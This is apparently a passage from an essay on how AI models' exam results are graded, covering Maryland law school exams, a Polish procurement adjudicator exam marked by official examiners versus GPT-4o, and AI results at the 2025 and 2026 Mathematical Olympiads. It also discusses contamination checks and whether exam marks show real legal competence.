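| Polish procurement exam, three models (2025) | The official examining committee | The official criteria | A fixed pass mark |
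| IMO, Google (2025) | IMO coordinators | The criteria for students | Contestants on the same problems |
| IMO, OpenAI (2025) | Three former medalists | Agreement among the three | Contestants on the same problems |
| IMO, Xiaohongshu and Huawei (2026) | IMO officials | The official judging process | Contestants on the same problems |

### Law school exams

In spring 2025, seven professors at the University of Maryland's law school gave their final exams to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. They graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025), o3 received three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, would have received grades between B+ and D.

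Grading on a curve avoids the main problem with GPT-4's essay marks. If a professor is too generous, the students' marks rise too, so the model's grade still shows roughly where its answer ranks in the class. But each grade depends on one class, and eight grades are a small sample.

The marking was not fully blind. For the next round, the professors planned to have the registrar paste the AI's answers into the usual exam software. They also planned to tell the model to make occasional spelling and grammar errors, as hurried students do, and to test whether they could still identify its answers. These plans suggest that removing the name from an answer may not be enough to hide that a model wrote it.

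Two of o3's lowest grades resulted more from the setup than from its ability to reason. In Administrative Law, it relied on *Chevron* because its training data did not include the decision that overruled it. In Secured Transactions, the professors forgot to give it a key part of the exam instructions. On a third exam, they gave o3 70,000 words of class notes, and it did slightly worse than without them.

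In spring 2026 the professors repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) lists its grades as two A+s, five others in the A range and a B+. The professors concluded that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 and arguably did worse. But its grades average slightly higher than o3's, although the two models are about level if o3's Administrative Law and Secured Transactions grades are left out. The professors acknowledge that the lack of improvement could be noise. It is unclear from the abstract whether they graded the exams blind, as they had planned.

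Models have also improved on multiple-choice legal tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports the first documented perfect score by a language model on an officially disclosed LSAT. Changing the prompt made no meaningful difference, though it did in Martínez's tests of GPT-4 on bar exam questions. GPT-4's 2023 result is a poor guide to what AI can do on legal exams now, because newer models can get top marks on some of them, including written exams that law professors grade against their own students' work.

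### An exam marked by official examiners

The Polish exam selects members of the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, on this exam. The Public Procurement Office, which supports the Chamber, started the project as a potential user of AI rather than a seller, to find out whether it could help the Chamber's adjudicators.

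The models took the 2025 exam after the human candidates had finished. The researchers did not know the questions in advance, kept to the candidates' time limits and submitted the output without corrections. The models could search statutes and past rulings, while the candidates had to rely on memory. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment from a description of a case, and the official committee marked it out of 100.

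The researchers also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, mark the same judgments. They gave it the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three models failed, and the committee would have disqualified them anyway for fundamental errors. The committee's and GPT-4o's scores differed most on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every model 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every model 28. GPT-4o also barely distinguished between the three judgments, even though the committee considered Bielik's far worse than the others.

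GPT-4o graded poorly even with a good rubric. It gave high marks to judgments that looked professional but cited provisions that did not exist or did not apply. The committee members admitted that they too had found the texts convincing at first glance. One of their comments on GPT-4.1's judgment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

The committee probably knew that it was marking AI answers, which could have made it stricter. It also reportedly gave contradictory feedback, faulting Claude for naming a panel of one adjudicator instead of three and GPT-4.1 for naming several instead of one, although both models had the same case. But many of the other errors are easy to check, such as a judgment dated before the appeal it decided, so harsh marking is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 50 points or more.

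The researchers did not test o3, which was getting A+s in Maryland the same year, so these marks do not show how well the best models of the time could do. The exam also covered a specialized area of Polish law, and the models had to write in the form of an official ruling.

The Polish results also don't rule out AI grading in general. Kevin Cope and five co-authors studied how well models grade law students' answers, according to TaxProf Blog's *Cope et. al*. Li reports in *Generative AI is now capable of grading law school exams; what's next?* that AI can apparently grade law exams almost as accurately as a person. Students' answers may be easier for a model to grade than other models' answers, because a student who doesn't know the law is less likely to write a polished judgment about it. When an AI grader is used to support a claim that an AI has passed an exam, the Polish results are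 a good reason to check the grader against human examiners on AI-written answers.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

IMO contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to write proofs for six problems, each worth 7 points. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) explains how the graders, called coordinators, mark the proofs. The coordinators first try the problem themselves and write a marking scheme before they see any papers. They then read the papers and meet the leader of each national team, who argues for the team's marks. The coordinators therefore have to justify their marks to someone who has read the same paper, although the marking is not blind.

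The scale is also more fixed than the one for bar exam essays. A complete proof gets 7 points regardless of how well other contestants did, and most papers got 0, 1 or 7 on the 2024 problem that vEnhance marked.

In 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2025) stated that IMO coordinators had graded and certified its results using the criteria for students. OpenAI instead appointed three former medalists, who marked its proofs independently and agreed on the scores, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*.

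Before the contest, Joseph Myers argued in an online discussion (Myers and Buzzard, 2025) that a proper comparison with human scores requires the same marking schemes, which are not public. He wanted AI developers to arrange for coordinators to mark their proofs after the students' papers. OpenAI did not do this, but the score would probably have been much the same if it had. Its model solved five problems and got nothing for the sixth, so the medalists mainly had to decide whether five proofs were complete. A marking scheme matters much more for partial credit, which accounts for almost every mark on a bar exam essay.

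Not everyone at the IMO accepted any of the AI results as official. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer grader that year, objected that consulting a couple of coordinators was very different from grading through channels that all the officials had endorsed. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organization could not validate the methods behind the results, including how much computing power the companies had used and whether people had helped. Coordinators can certify that a proof is correct, but they can't tell from the proof how many attempts it took.

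In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Xiaohongshu and Huawei, announced perfect scores of 42, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu told AFP that human intervention was forbidden and that it had sent its solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading. A promotional article on China.com, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), quotes Dolinar confirming Huawei's score. Neither account names the markers, but both suggest that the IMO graded the solutions, rather than graders chosen by the companies.

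Even official marks can be credited to the wrong model. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits the score to a model called dots-note-3.0. But van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, points out that Xiaohongshu used a special branch of the model inside a purpose-built system that repeatedly wrote proofs and used tools to check and improve them. The model the company released in August was not the one used for the exam.

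AFP mentions four more perfect scores that month, from models that Deedy Das, an investor, tested. It does not report who marked those proofs.

### Were the questions in the training data?

A model can also score well because it saw the questions or their answers during training, a problem known as contamination. Katz and colleagues relied on OpenAI's check, which found none. According to OpenAI's technical report, the check searched the training data for short strings of characters from each question, which catches copies but can miss paraphrases. Contamination is also less likely for the essays because the questions are from July 2022 and most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021.

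Outsiders can't repeat the check without the training data. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* describes large commercial models as essentially black boxes for this reason, among others. A simpler safeguard is to use an exam written after the model was trained, as the Polish researchers and the companies at the IMO did.

In the Polish study, GPT-4.1 with the researchers' search system answered 88% of the multiple-choice questions from previous years correctly but only 74% of those on the 2025 exam. Without search, it scored 78% and 72%. Contamination is one possible explanation, but the researchers had also used the old exams to design their search system, and they suspected that the exams differed in difficulty. The 2025 exam had only 50 questions, so the drop of six percentage points without search amounts to three questions.

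New questions have a drawback in law because a model that has not seen the exam may not have seen the latest cases either, as o3's Administrative Law exam illustrates. The Maryland professors therefore planned to supply any relevant new cases with the next exam, to test legal analysis without penalizing the model for its training date.

### Do good marks show that a model can do legal work?

Even perfect grading would show only how good the exam answers were. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, argues that people who equate legal work with producing text overlook why lawyers produce it and how much expertise it takes. She also warns that fluent writing hides mistakes, especially from less competent readers. The Polish committee's reaction supports this warning, since the AI judgments briefly misled even its experienced members.

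Mik goes further and argues that language models cannot understand text or perform complex reasoning. That claim looks weaker now, because it is hard to reconcile with complete proofs for all six IMO problems or A+ answers to law school exams. Her point about legal work does not depend on it, because a model could reason well and still be unreliable at tasks that an exam leaves out.

Finding the relevant facts is one such task. Karp and colleagues note that an exam question gives the important details clearly and often omits irrelevant ones, while in a real case the adjudicator has to extract the important details from a collection of legal documents. The MPT is closer to practice than an essay question, but the examiners still choose which facts and laws to supply. Lawyers also have to question clients, notice when a document is missing and decide whether a case is worth pursuing.

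Human examinees don't do all of this in an exam either. Licensing bodies accept that limitation partly because a person who can analyze an unfamiliar legal problem has usually acquired other skills too, and law school and supervised work provide further evidence. A model may have some of these skills without the others. In the Polish study, GPT-4.1 extracted dates, fees and other formal details from 101 test cases with about 98% accuracy, yet it got no points for its use of legal provisions in the written exam. A human candidate who handled formal details that well would probably have earned a few points there.

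Mik also observes that many legal questions have more than one defensible answer. This makes legal essays harder to grade than mathematical proofs, but it doesn't make the marks arbitrary, because an invented statute, for example, is a mistake on any reading of the law.

### Exams as a measure of progress

Exams are more useful for comparing models with one another, because some of the grading problems then largely cancel out. If the same people mark two models by the same standard, a scale that is too generous should raise both scores. The gap between ChatGPT's and GPT-4's essay marks is therefore good evidence of progress, as is the gap between GPT-4-turbo's and o3's grades in Maryland.

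Results at the IMO also improved quickly. In 2024 Google's system solved four of the six problems in two to three days. A year later Google and OpenAI solved five, and in 2026 Xiaohongshu and Huawei solved all six. The problems and the rules for AI entrants changed from year to year, so the scores measure this improvement only roughly, but the upward trend is clear.

A single year's result can still reveal very little. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI solved in 2025 were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. A model could have improved substantially between those two levels without gaining a point. In the 2026 contest, two systems that both score 42, the maximum, may still differ greatly in ability.
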